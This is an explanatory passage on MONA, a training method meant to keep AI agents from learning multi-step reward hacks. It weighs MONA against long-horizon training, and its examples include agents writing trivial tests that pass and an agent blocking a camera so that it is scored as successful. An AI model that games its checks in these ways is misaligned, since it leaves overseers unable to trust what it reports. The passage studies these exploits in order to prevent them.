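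Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step exploits are usually easier to detect, and that developers should choose steps small enough to judge accurately. A single message is easy to read, but a step that lets an agent write and run a long program may hide an exploit with many parts. But smaller steps require more forecasts, and each step's effect may be harder to predict.

MONA also doesn't guarantee that multi-step exploits will never appear. An agent may take the first step because it looks useful, without planning the exploit, and then exploit the result. A model may also pursue a multi-step exploit because of something it learned before MONA training began.

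### How far ahead training should look

CollabLLM, REFUEL and most turn-level credit methods try to use later results to score earlier turns, while MONA prevents this. The two approaches address opposite mistakes. In the cover-letter example, short-sighted raters prefer a generic letter, although later results show that asking about the job works better. In the coding example, later results make trivial tests look better than they are.

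Unlike ordinary turn-by-turn training, MONA rewards each turn partly for how much the overseer expects it to help later. If the overseer predicts that asking about the job will lead to a better letter, MONA also teaches the policy to ask. Knox's regret model describes raters who already judge this way. MONA loses the benefit of looking ahead only where the overseer fails to predict that benefit.

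Long-horizon training is better when the final check is reliable and the policy can't influence it, as with a protected database or a proof checker. MONA is better when the policy can affect how people or programs judge it, a hidden failure would do serious harm, and people can judge the individual steps.

The severity of exploits matters as well as their frequency. Suppose MONA succeeds on 60% of tasks, while long-horizon training succeeds on 75% but uses a harmful exploit on another 2%. If each exploit cancels the benefit of five successes, long-horizon training is still ahead by 5 points. If each cancels ten, MONA is ahead by 5 points.

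A developer can also choose a horizon in between. The policy then learns from real rewards over the next few steps and from the overseer's forecast for later steps. This method completely removes real rewards beyond the horizon, whereas a discount factor only shrinks them. In the camera task, a longer horizon generally improved performance but made the exploit more likely. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer before the agent learned to cheat. The safe horizon therefore depends on how many steps the shortest exploit takes, which a developer usually doesn't know in advance.
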